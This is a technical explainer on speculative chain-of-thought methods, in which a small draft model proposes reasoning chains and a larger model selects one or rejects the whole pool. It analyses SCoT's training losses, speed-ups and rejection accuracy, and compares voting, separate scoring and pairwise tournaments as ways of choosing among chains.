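# Using a stronger model to select among drafted reasoning chains, or to reject them all

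## Drafts, candidate pools and the model that judges them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a problem that takes several steps, it usually does better if it writes out the steps before the answer. These steps are its reasoning chain, or chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer".

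Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per problem, and a large model needs a full pass through its network for each token. One way to reduce this computation is to have a small, fast draft model write a pool of candidate chains. A selector then accepts one of them or rejects them all. The selector is often the large target model, whose accuracy the system is meant to match with less computation.

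### Why several drafts beat one

The drafts differ because the draft model samples. At each position it gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at $T=0.5$, 73% at $T=1$ and 62% at $T=2$. At $T=0$ the model always picks the top token, so it writes the same chain every time. Above zero, it sometimes picks an unlikely token. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, writing "add" instead of "multiply" can change the rest of the chain.

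At temperature zero, a model either always solves a given question or never does. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures and found two common patterns. On some questions, the success rate starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. On others, it starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then falls. Sampling at a higher temperature can help with the second kind of question, where the model's default chain is wrong but it can still produce a correct one.

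If one attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. For $p=0.3$ and five drafts that is 17%, so the pool contains a correct chain 83% of the time. This calculation applies to a single question, not to a model's average across questions. A model that always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest also averages 30%, but extra drafts don't help it.

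The important measure for a whole set of problems is coverage, the share whose pool holds at least one correct candidate. With $n$ samples, this is pass@n. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) estimated it by drawing $N$ samples per problem, counting the $C$ correct ones, and computing the chance that a random $k$ of them include a success, $1-\binom{N-C}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$. On a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

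The pattern holds for newer models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran models on 100 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. Tmax-9B, with 9 billion parameters, succeeded 55.1% of the time with one attempt, and with 32 attempts it solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, succeeded 72.8% of the time with one attempt. If the small model had had a 55% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all of them in 32 attempts, but about 16% remained unsolved. On easier problems, five drafts can be enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for LLMs through Speculative Chain-of-Thought*, found that the best of five chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to a 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems.

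"Best of five" there means best according to the answer key, which no deployed system has, so coverage is an upper limit on what a selector can achieve. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out that a selector confined to the candidates cannot supply an answer that nobody drafted, and that it can make results worse as well as better. Suvarna and colleagues measured how far real selectors fall below the limit by giving several models the same pools of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. A random pick succeeded on 42.0% of tasks, and a perfect one would have succeeded on 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54.2%, and GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%. The stronger selector helped a good deal but still missed almost half of the possible gain over a random pick.

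Coverage can also mislead, because most studies call a chain correct if its final answer is correct. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) increased the samples drawn from a 4-billion-parameter model from 1,024 to 13,312 per question on competition mathematics. A few more correct answers appeared, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind them and found it invalid. The model had merely had more chances to guess. Five drafts offer far fewer chances, at least when the answer is an arbitrary number. On a four-option multiple-choice test, however, five blind guesses contain the right answer 76% of the time, so high coverage there is little evidence that the chains are sound.

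### From exact token checks to judged chains

The terms "draft model" and "target model" come from speculative decoding. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. The draft model proposes a few tokens, and the target model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for a token and $p(x)$ the target's. The system keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. Suppose the draft model gives "multiply" a probability of 0.6 and the target gives it 0.4. The system keeps "multiply"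 two times in three, which brings its frequency down to 0.4. If a token has probability 0.1 under the draft model and 0.3 under the target, the system always keeps it when drafted, and the replacement draws supply the missing 0.2. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) gives a short proof that accepted drafts contribute $\min(p,q)$ and replacements contribute the remainder, which adds up to exactly $p$. The output therefore follows the target model's distribution whatever the quality of the drafts, and a bad draft model only makes generation slower. Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times this way.

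Some systems relax the rule even for tokens. Some resample from $p$ after a rejection, which *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as approximate but widely used. Others accept any token above a probability threshold. Exactness is impractical for whole chains. If each token had a 90% chance of acceptance, a chain of 100 tokens would be accepted in full about three times in 100,000. Most of the rejections would also be unnecessary, because different tokens can express the same reasoning, as in "subtract 5 from 24" and "24 minus 5". *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) gives this mismatch as a main reason for checking reasoning by its meaning.

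Systems that draft whole chains, or whole steps of a chain, therefore check whether the draft is right instead of whether the target model would have written it with the same probability, so they lose the guarantee of matching the target's distribution. Liu and He claim a match only "up to verification errors", and Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Vanguard*, "Everything then depends on the judge".

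Exact speculative decoding reproduces the target model's distribution, errors included, so it can never be more accurate than the target on average. A judged system can be more accurate, because the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Mao and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter draft model with a good external judge was at least as accurate as its 8-billion-parameter target on web, phone and household-robot tasks, with the target writing only a minority of the steps. But a lenient judge lowers accuracy. In Liu and He's comparison, one earlier step-checking method at its looser setting averaged 64.8% over five benchmarks, while the target model alone averaged 82.0%.

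### Five outcomes of one decision

A small problem shows what can happen. Pens come in packs of 6. Mia buys 4 packs and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left? The answer is 19, and the draft model writes three chains:

- Draft A: 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens, and 24 − 5 = 19.
- Draft B: 6 + 4 = 10 pens, and 10 − 5 = 5.
- Draft C: 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens, and 24 + 5 = 29.

Besides the three drafts, the selector has an explicit None option for when no candidate is correct. It can accept A, the correct draft. It can accept B or C and miss the correct answer that was available. Or it can choose None, which is a false rejection because A is correct.

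If the draft model also makes an arithmetic error in its first chain, the result is draft D, in which 4 packs of 6 make 26 pens and 26 − 5 = 21. A pool of B, C and D is all-wrong, so the right choice is "none", and accepting any of the three drafts is a false acceptance.

The last column gives real counts, calculated from the totals and rates that *GRACE* (2026) reports for 263 decisions. The system answers questions about tables of data by running up to four analyses in parallel, after which a selector accepts one or rejects them all. These candidates are complete analyses, so they are only loosely comparable to plain reasoning chains, but the decision has the same form.

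| Pool | Selector's decision | Outcome | Pens example | Decisions in *GRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a correct chain | Accepts a correct chain | Correct selection | A from A, B, C | 176 |
| Holds a correct chain | Accepts a wrong chain | Wrong selection | B or C from A, B, C | 17 |
| Holds a correct chain | Rejects the pool | False rejection | None for A, B, C | 11 |
| All-wrong | Rejects the pool | Correct rejection | None for B, C, D | 6 |
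| All-wrong | Accepts a wrong chain | False acceptance | B, C or D from B, C, D | 53 |

When a pool contained a correct candidate, the selector chose a correct one 86.3% of the time. This was partly because most of the drafts were correct, so a random pick would have been right 62.9% of the time overall. When every candidate was wrong, the selector rejected the pool only 10.2% of the time. Of its 17 rejections, 11 were of pools that contained a correct answer. Of the 70 wrong answers it accepted, 53 came from pools with no correct answer, where even perfect ranking would not have helped.

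Draft D shows how a model can be good at ranking drafts but bad at rejecting them. D uses the right method but makes one multiplication error, so it should rank above B and C. A selector that puts D first has ranked the pool correctly, but if it then accepts D, it returns a wrong answer. Comparing the drafts is enough to rank them but may not expose the error. To reject D, the selector has to check whether D is correct, which means working out 4 × 6.

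Overall accuracy combines the ability to pick a correct chain with the ability to reject a pool that has none, and the mix of pools determines how much each counts. If 90% of pools hold a correct chain, a selector that never rejects can still score up to 90%. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) avoids this by giving the selector two sets of candidates for each problem, one with the right answer and one without, and weighting the two conditions equally.

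### Rejection, fallback and abstention

The value of a correct rejection depends on what the system does next. Papers tend to use "abstaining" for any of three successive events. Rejection is the selector's decision to accept nothing in the pool, fallback is the system's next attempt at an answer, and abstention is what the user sees if the system ultimately produces no answer.

After a rejection, the target model solves the problem itself in Wang and colleagues' Speculative Chain-of-Thought (SCoT), but writes only the rejected step in *Vanguard*. *GRACE* reports its rejections as abstentions, but each one triggers a retry with new, more varied drafts, and almost half of the affected questions end with a correct answer rather than a refusal. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", and this report uses the word in that sense.

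A false rejection loses a correct answer if the system has no fallback, but with a strong fallback it wastes time and may still end in the right answer. In the pens problem, if the selector rejects A, B and C and passes the problem to a capable target model, the system will still return 19, but later.

### An all-wrong pool is not an unanswerable question

Every draft in the pool B, C, D is wrong, but the problem has an answer. Suvarna and colleagues report a real case in which Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one terminal task, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32. It made sense there to reject the whole pool and pass the task to the larger model.

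If the question said only that Mia buys "some packs" of pens, no amount of further work could answer it. A fallback would waste computation or, worse, invent the missing quantity, so the system should tell the user what is missing. The pool could still contain a correct candidate, because a selector should accept a chain that ends with "the number of packs is not given".

Much of the published work on abstention concerns questions of this second type. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) call for abstention on questions that have no answer or that a model cannot answer directly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that large reasoning models often carry an internal signal that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. This resembles false acceptance and may share some of its causes, but the task is different. A model can spot the missing number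 of packs by reading the question alone, but it has to check the work to reject draft D. Scores on unanswerable questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a selector rejects all-wrong pools.

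## Speculative Chain-of-Thought, step by step

Speculative Chain-of-Thought, or SCoT, applies the None option to pools of five whole reasoning chains. Wang and colleagues posted the paper in April 2025, revised it in May, and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a collection attached to a leading conference on language processing. The numbers below come from the May revision, and the published abstract gives the same speed figures.

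In the main pair of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B drafts and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the target. Both are from early 2025. A second pair from the same series is built on Llama models and has 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### From question to answer

A reasoning model of this kind writes its chain between two special markers and then writes an answer for the user. SCoT takes the chain from the draft model when it can, but the target model always writes the answer. Each question goes through four steps:

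1. The draft model writes five chains in parallel, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 5,000 tokens each. It also uses nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the likeliest tokens, up to a fixed total probability.
2. The system puts the question and the five chains into one prompt, numbered Reason 1 to Reason 5, and adds a sixth entry: "All reasoning paths above are wrong." The prompt asks for the number of the best path and breaks off where that number should come.
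3. The target model reads the prompt in a single forward pass, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The system compares only the numbers 1 to 6 and takes the most probable.
4. If the number is between 1 and 5, the target writes the final answer from the question and the chosen chain. If it is 6, the target writes its own chain and then the answer.

For $n$ drafts, with $q$ the question, $T_1$ to $T_n$ the drafts, $T_{n+1}$ the None entry and $S$ the prompt template, the choice is

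$$\text{index}=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n+1\}} P_M\big(i \mid S(q,T_1,\dots,T_{n+1})\big)$$

The target writes nothing before it decides. In the pens problem, it would have to detect in one pass that 4 × 6 is not 26. This makes the decision fast, but it is also a reason to expect the target to miss more small errors than a written check would.

The rule also compares None with each draft separately, so it can reject all the drafts even when their combined probability is higher than None's. Suppose the target model gives None a probability of 0.3, three correct drafts 0.2 each and two wrong drafts 0.05 each. The system rejects all five drafts, although the three correct ones have a combined probability of 0.6.

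After the target accepts a draft, it still writes the final answer and can complete or correct the draft. *Small Drafts, Big Verdict* (2025) goes further. To answer questions about images dense with text and figures, its strong model reads all the drafts in one call and writes an answer directly, without having to select a draft.

### Training the draft model to be brief

A draft model that writes five times as fast as the target saves no time if its chains are five times as long. Wang and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter draft model repeated itself and rechecked its work far more than the 32-billion-parameter target. They reported that its chains on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, were on average more than four times as long as the target's. However, the averages in their tables, 606 tokens for the draft model and 302 for the target, suggest they were about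 twice as long.

They fixed this by imitation. The target wrote chains for 1,500 GSM8K training questions, and the draft model learned to predict those chains token by token. If the question is $x$ and the target's chain has tokens $y_1$ to $y_l$, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the draft model gives to each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{draft}}=-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

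The training used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but its rank-8 correction has only 16,000 numbers to learn. After training, the corrections merge into the weights, so they add no running time.

GSM8K drafts fell from an average of 606 tokens to 193, shorter than the target's own chains. Drafts also became shorter on harder mathematics, by 43% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 12% on the Olympiad benchmark. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama draft model, drafts became 56% shorter on GSM8K but only 2% shorter on CollegeMath, where SCoT also gained the least speed.

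Wang and colleagues call this step "thinking behavior alignment". It changes how the draft model writes and may change how often it is right, but they don't report the accuracy of single drafts before and after alignment.

### What the selection loss rewards

The target model needed training too. Without it, the target never chose the None entry for any pool, so SCoT had no working way to reject all the drafts. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes SCoT as training-free, which is wrong for both models.

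For this second fine-tuning, the draft model wrote a pool of chains for each of 500 GSM8K training problems, and Wang and colleagues compared the chains with the answer key. The label for a pool is the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of numbers that belong to correct drafts. If no draft is correct, the label is the number of the None entry. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\min_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\big\{-\log p(y \mid S(q,T_1,\dots,T_{n+1}))\big\}$$

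The loss depends only on the most probable of the correct numbers. In one of the published training examples, the question is how long a couch is, and drafts 1, 4 and 5 reach the right answer of 18 feet. If the target gives draft 4 a probability of 0.5, drafts 1 and 5 0.15 each, and the wrong entries the remaining 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If the target moved the whole 0.8 to draft 4, the loss would drop to 0.22. If it spread the 0.8 evenly over the three correct drafts, the loss would rise to 1.32, even though the chance of naming a correct one would be the same. A loss based on the total probability of the correct drafts would be 0.22 in all three cases.

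Training therefore pushes the target model to concentrate its probability on one correct draft, usually the one it already rates most probable. This suits the decision rule because a single draft at 0.6 would beat None at 0.3, whereas None would win if that 0.6 were split evenly among three correct drafts.

The loss does not train the target to choose a sound chain over one that reaches the right answer by luck. The prompt specifies the "best" path, but choosing any path with the right answer satisfies the loss equally well. A short derivation scores no better than a rambling one, and a chain with two errors that cancel out scores as well as one with none.

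The loss also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. When the pool contains a correct draft, probability on a wrong draft increases the loss as much as probability on None. In use, accepting a wrong draft is worse, because SCoT has a fallback when None is chosen. A designer who cared more about accuracy than speed would want to weight the two mistakes differently, but SCoT's loss has no setting for that.

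Only pools in which every chain is wrong can teach the target model to give "None" a higher probability, and it was probably trained on few of them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many, but if the training pools resembled the test pools, one in ten was all-wrong, or about 50 examples. They name limited training data as one reason for the weaker results on such pools.

The labels are also noisy. In the couch pool, draft 3 starts listing the alphabet after the words "3 feet", then describes the right calculation without carrying it out. Draft 2 also leaves the calculation undone, and both are labeled wrong. In the published example of an all-wrong pool, a boy gets 5 video games for his birthday, buys 12, 24 and 48 over three years, and receives 5 every Christmas, for a total of 104. Draft 3 correctly reaches 89 before the Christmas games, says that 15 more must be added, and stops. The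 draft is labeled wrong and the pool is labeled None. If the target had picked that draft, it would very likely have added 89 and 15 while writing the final answer and returned 104. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes a similar problem in other small-model systems, where candidates may be fragments or partial solutions, and correct reasoning doesn't count because the answer isn't in the required form.

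### How much time it saves

SCoT shortened the average thinking time on all five benchmarks with both pairs of models, by a factor of 1.26 to 2.92. The table compares it with ordinary token-by-token speculative decoding. A value below 1 means the method was slower than the target model alone. The last column, calculated from the reported averages, compares the number of chain tokens the 32-billion-parameter target still wrote under SCoT with the number it writes alone.

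| Benchmark | SCoT, 32B target | Speculative decoding, 32B | SCoT, 70B target | Speculative decoding, 70B | Chain tokens still written by the 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.63 | 15% |
| MATH (competitions) | 2.92 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.49 | 7% |
| GaoKao (Chinese university entrance) | 2.31 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 20% |
| CollegeMath | 2.18 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 10% |
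| Olympiad | 1.90 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 0.58 | 42% |

The time per problem is roughly

$$t \approx t_{\text{drafts}} + t_{\text{selection}} + f\,t_{\text{target}}$$

where $t_{\text{target}}$ is the target's normal thinking time and $f$ is the share in the last column. On Olympiad problems $f$ is 0.42, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.4 even if drafting and selection took no time. Of the 576 seconds that SCoT spent on an average Olympiad problem, about 460 went to chains that the target wrote after a rejection. On GSM8K the proportions are reversed, and about two thirds of the 11.8 seconds went to drafting and selection.

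The system also has to wait for the longest of the five drafts. On GaoKao problems, the average draft has 1,487 tokens, but the longest in a pool averages 2,767. The 32-billion-parameter target is about 21 times as large as its draft model, while the 70-billion-parameter target is only about 9 times as large as its own. Wang and colleagues give this as a main reason for the larger target's smaller gains.

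SCoT saves time because the target model processes the drafts in parallel instead of generating its own chain token by token. However, it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. On GSM8K, the target processes five drafts of about 193 tokens each, or 965 tokens in total, where on its own it would have generated 302. Processing a draft token takes about as much arithmetic as generating one. The time advantage would probably be smaller on a server already busy with many users, where arithmetic is the scarce resource.

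The comparison with speculative decoding favours SCoT in every case except CollegeMath with the Llama pair. It is slightly uneven, because Wang and colleagues used the original draft models for speculative decoding, without training them to match the target, and let them propose at most five tokens at a time. Speculative decoding also preserves the target's output distribution, apart from small deviations at reduced numerical precision, while SCoT can lose accuracy.

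These speed-ups cover only the thinking phase. With the Qwen pair, the final answers became shorter, falling from 2,952 to 2,179 tokens on Olympiad problems. With the Llama pair, they became longer on four of the five benchmarks, for example rising from 840 to 1,068 tokens on Olympiad problems, so a user would see somewhat less than the reported gain.

### Selection and rejection on 500 problems

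To measure how well the tuned target model selects, Wang and colleagues sorted 500 GSM8K test problems by whether any drafted chain was correct. The model chose a correct chain for 85.1% of the 450 problems that had one, and rejected every chain for 52.0% of the 50 problems that had none.

That is about 383 correct selections and 26 correct rejections, or 409 right decisions out of 500. In 24 of the failures, every draft was wrong and the target model accepted one instead of rejecting them all. In the other 67, a correct draft was available, but the target model either picked a wrong one or rejected them all.

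The overall rate is 82% despite the poor rejection because nine pools in ten held a correct chain. A selector that picked equally well but could not reject would still have made 77% of the decisions correctly. The 52% rejection rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 all-wrong pools, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 65%. Training clearly raised the target's rejection rate above zero, but the sample is too small to show whether the target now catches more than half of all-wrong pools.

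Comparing 85.1% with 52.0% somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two skills, because a pool with a correct chain can have several right entries. In the couch example, three of the six are right, so a blind guess would succeed half the time. In an all-wrong pool, only None is right, so a blind guess succeeds one time in six. The untuned target did worse than blind guessing on all-wrong pools, which suggests that it was strongly inclined to accept a chain, not just unable to see errors.

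How the 67 failures divide matters because only false rejections lead to the fallback. The token counts allow a rough estimate. On GSM8K the target still wrote 15% of its usual chain tokens. If its chains after a rejection were as long as usual, it rejected about 75 pools, of which 26 were all-wrong and 49 held a correct draft. But the rejected problems are probably harder than average. If they needed chains twice as long, the target rejected about 37 pools, only 11 of them falsely. Both estimates are consistent with the published results.

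### What rejection added to accuracy

SCoT answered 435 of the 500 GSM8K problems correctly (87.0%), but the selector picked a correct draft only about 383 times. If both figures refer to the same problems, at least 52 right answers came from other cases. The 26 correct rejections account for at most 26 of these, and only if the target solved every one. In the rest, the selector must have made a mistake by the official labels, but the system still got the answer right. Some were presumably false rejections that the target then solved. In others, the selector may have chosen a draft like the one that stopped at 89 plus 15.

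Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time, and concluded that each part helps. Removing rejection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on both GSM8K and Olympiad but didn't change it on MATH, which is weak evidence that rejection helps.

The 1.4-point gain amounts to 7 of the 500 answers. A single score of 87.0% has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way, and the difference between two independent scores like that has a margin of more than 4. But both versions of SCoT were tested on the same problems, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many individual answers changed. If rejection corrected 7 wrong answers and turned no right answers wrong, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If it corrected 9 and turned 2 wrong, the net gain would still be 7, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven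 about 6.5% of the time. The published totals don't show which of these happened, and they leave out the variation between training runs, which Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere as a cause of fluctuating accuracy.

A net gain of 7 is also small compared with the 26 all-wrong pools that the selector rejected. The target plausibly failed many of those problems too, since problems that all five drafts get wrong tend to be hard.

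The MATH result is easier to explain. The target model generated only 7% of its usual chain tokens there, so it seldom rejected the drafts, and the option to reject them couldn't make much difference.

On Olympiad problems the selector rejected often, and the ablation makes rejection look less worthwhile. Without it, an average problem would have taken about 116 seconds instead of 576, a speed-up of more than nine times over the target model alone. Fallback added 460 seconds per problem and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The number of Olympiad problems isn't stated, but with 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, a single score would have a margin of error of more than 4 points. Perhaps the target failed on most of the problems it took over, or perhaps many of the rejected pools held a correct draft, so that the system generated a new chain to reach an answer it already had. The 5,000-token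 limit may also contribute, because the target's own Olympiad chains average 8,431 tokens and some drafts presumably end before they reach an answer. Rejection and coverage figures for this benchmark would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report them only for GSM8K.

### One to eight drafts

Wang and colleagues varied the number of drafts from one to eight on GSM8K with the Qwen pair. With two drafts, SCoT was only modestly faster than the target model alone, but it was more accurate. Adding drafts generally made the system faster, while accuracy fluctuated and tended to fall when there were too many. They chose five drafts as the best setting for speed with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

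Drafting more chains saves time. The drafts run in parallel, so extra ones add little delay, and whenever they prevent a rejection, the target doesn't have to generate a long chain itself. Wang and colleagues therefore take a higher speed-up as a sign that the target accepts more drafts.

Some of those extra acceptances may be wrong. On a question that the draft model solves 30% of the time, going from five drafts to eight raises the chance of at least one correct chain from 83% to 94%. On a question that it never solves, the same change adds three more wrong chains, and the target might choose any of them over None. Both effects make the system faster, but the second makes it less accurate. Wang and colleagues say that too many chains make errors harder for the target to detect. *Correct but Unselectable* gives the same warning about small models in general, because an added candidate may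 be a wrong answer that the verifier picks.

The selector's training also confounds this result. More entries make the right choice harder to learn from the same 500 problems, so a drop in accuracy at seven or eight drafts could reflect too little training data rather than a limit on how many chains a model can compare. The small lead over the target with two drafts could easily be luck, since it comes from one benchmark and the results fluctuate this much.

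### Harder problems and newer models

GSM8K is the easiest of the five benchmarks. Rejection matters more on harder ones because more of their pools have only wrong chains. If half the pools contained only wrong chains and the selector kept its GSM8K accuracy on each type of pool, 69% of its decisions would be correct instead of 82%, and 24% of all problems would end in a false acceptance instead of 5%.

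The rates would probably not hold, though. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that larger verifiers were no better than small ones at judging answers to hard problems, and that verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong responses when a stronger model had written them. SCoT's selector had an easier task in both respects, since it judged grade-school problems and drafts from a model of 1.5 billion parameters. A better draft model would produce fewer pools in which every draft is wrong, but the errors in those pools would likely be harder to spot.

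GSM8K is now poorly suited to testing rejection. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, three models of 24 to 72 billion parameters attempted its problems four times each, and 99.0% of the pools contained a correct answer. A majority vote was right 96.9% of the time. With drafts of that quality, 500 problems would produce only about 5 pools with no correct answer, far too few to measure rejection.

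No one appears to have repeated SCoT with newer models. The nearest evidence comes from systems that apply a similar idea to single reasoning steps. Liu and He tested step-level checking on the same two Qwen-based DeepSeek models and on a pair from the later Qwen3 series. One of their baselines, an earlier method, traded accuracy for speed in much the same way on both pairs. With Qwen3, its looser setting averaged 68.0% accuracy at 1.36 times the target model's speed, and its stricter setting averaged 80.5% at 1.09 times. But this method scores one draft at a time against a threshold, so its results are only weak evidence about choosing among several drafts or rejecting them all.

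*SpecCoT* and *Vanguard* are easy to confuse with SCoT or mistake for its successors. In *SpecCoT*, Shi and colleagues (2025) also have a large model select a draft or reject them all, but for steps within a chain, and report that this cuts latency by a factor of 1.7 to 4.1. *Vanguard*, by Mao and colleagues, uses the same choice at each step of an agent's work. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) criticizes many methods for sharing reasoning between models because they need specific training, as SCoT does, and proposes a framework that works with whole responses from unmodified models.

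The need for training limits SCoT in practice, since each new pair of models requires both fine-tunings. Both fine-tunings used grade-school mathematics, and Wang and colleagues tested SCoT only on mathematics and warn that it may perform differently elsewhere. They also warn that answering from another model's chain can change what the target would otherwise have said and may lead to harmful output. The None entry does not protect against this, because the selector learned to use it only for wrong answers to mathematics problems.

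## Ways to compare candidate chains

A selector can count how often each final answer appears, score each chain on its own, compare chains in pairs, or read the whole pool at once. These methods can give different results for the same pool. In the pens problem, where the right answer is 19, draft A gets 19, B gets 5, C gets 29 by adding the 5 pens given away, and D gets 21 by calculating 4 × 6 as 26. A new draft, E, adds 6 four times to get 24, then repeats C's mistake and also gets 29.

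The table shows what each method returns if the selector can identify which operations the problem needs, but rechecks a multiplication only when two chains in its input give different results for it. The call counts are minimums and don't include repeats.

| Method | What the selector reads | Calls for n candidates | Result for A to E | Can it reject the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers only | 0 | 29 (wrong) | Not without a minimum share of votes |
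| Separate scoring | One chain at a time | n | D, 21 (wrong) | Yes, with a minimum score |
| Pairwise knockout | Two chains at a time | n − 1 | A, 19 (right) | No |
| Listwise choice | All chains together | 1 | A, 19 (right) | Only with a None option |

### Voting over final answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the reasoning. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each chain and returns the most frequent one:

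$$a^*=\arg\max_a |\{i : a_i=a\}|$$

In the example, 29 gets two votes and every other answer gets one. Voting works because correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect chains tend to reach different ones. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes, it can fail when the majority converges on a wrong answer. If the draft model's most likely answer is wrong, extra drafts make that answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out proofs.

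Majority voting is hard to beat. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) drew eight chains per problem from Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. A single chain was right 50.9% of the time and a majority vote 67.9%, while choosing the chain a reward model scored highest gave 59.4% at best. When they switched off the draft model's long reasoning, the better reward model beat the vote, 26.3% to 18.1%, and a single chain was right 11.8% of the time. Weak drafts seldom agree on the right answer, so a scorer has more room to improve on the vote.

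A plain vote always returns an answer. A system could require a minimum share of the votes, but even a unanimous answer can be wrong. In *ReSolve*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) drew four chains for each of 130 competition problems. All the readable answers agreed for 86 of the problems, but the shared answer was wrong for 12 of them.

### Scoring each chain separately

A separate scorer reads the question and one chain, and returns a number. It can be a reward model, which is a network that learns to rate solutions, or an ordinary language model that answers whether the chain is correct. In the second case, the score is the probability of "yes":

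$$s_i=P(\text{yes}\mid q,T_i)$$

If the model reasons before giving its verdict, the system can sample several verdicts on each chain and use the fraction that are "yes" as the chain's score. It then returns either the chain with the highest score or the answer whose chains have the highest total score.

Suppose the scorer gives A 0.90, D 0.92, C and E 0.15 each, and B 0.05. D wins, because nothing in D contradicts the claim that 4 × 6 is 26. Adding up the scores for each answer doesn't help, since the total for 29 is only 0.30.

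Because separate scoring rates each chain on its own, the system can reject any pool whose best score is too low. That fails in this example too, because any minimum high enough to reject D would also reject A. To rank the chains, the scorer needs only the right order within a pool, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out, though a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance.

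### Knockout in pairs

In a knockout, the selector compares two chains at a time, and the one it picks advances to the next round. Here A beats B, D beats C, and E has no match in the first round. The selector then compares A with D, finds 24 in one chain and 26 in the other, checks the multiplication and picks A. A then beats E.

In a knockout tournament, every match removes one chain, so $n$ candidates need $n-1$ matches, played in about $\log_2 n$ successive rounds. Comparing every pair would take $n(n-1)/2$ matches, which for 64 candidates means 2,016 instead of 63. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats each comparison $K$ times and uses the majority result, which takes $K(n-1)$ calls. Many systems also run each match in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position in the prompt.

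In a knockout tournament, one bad judgment can eliminate the only correct chain. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), the judges preferred the correct chain in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and a wrong one, depending on the task and model. A lone correct chain among eight has to win three matches, which it would do 48% to 79% of the time if the matches were independent. Pools with several correct chains are safer, and reshuffling the bracket made little difference to the overall results.

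Other tournaments eliminate nobody. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which concerns a programming olympiad, has each candidate play a fixed number of random opponents and ranks them by wins. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, have the judge rate both chains in a match from 1 to 10, and they weight the result by the gap between the ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$:

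$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,\tau\right),\qquad \mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

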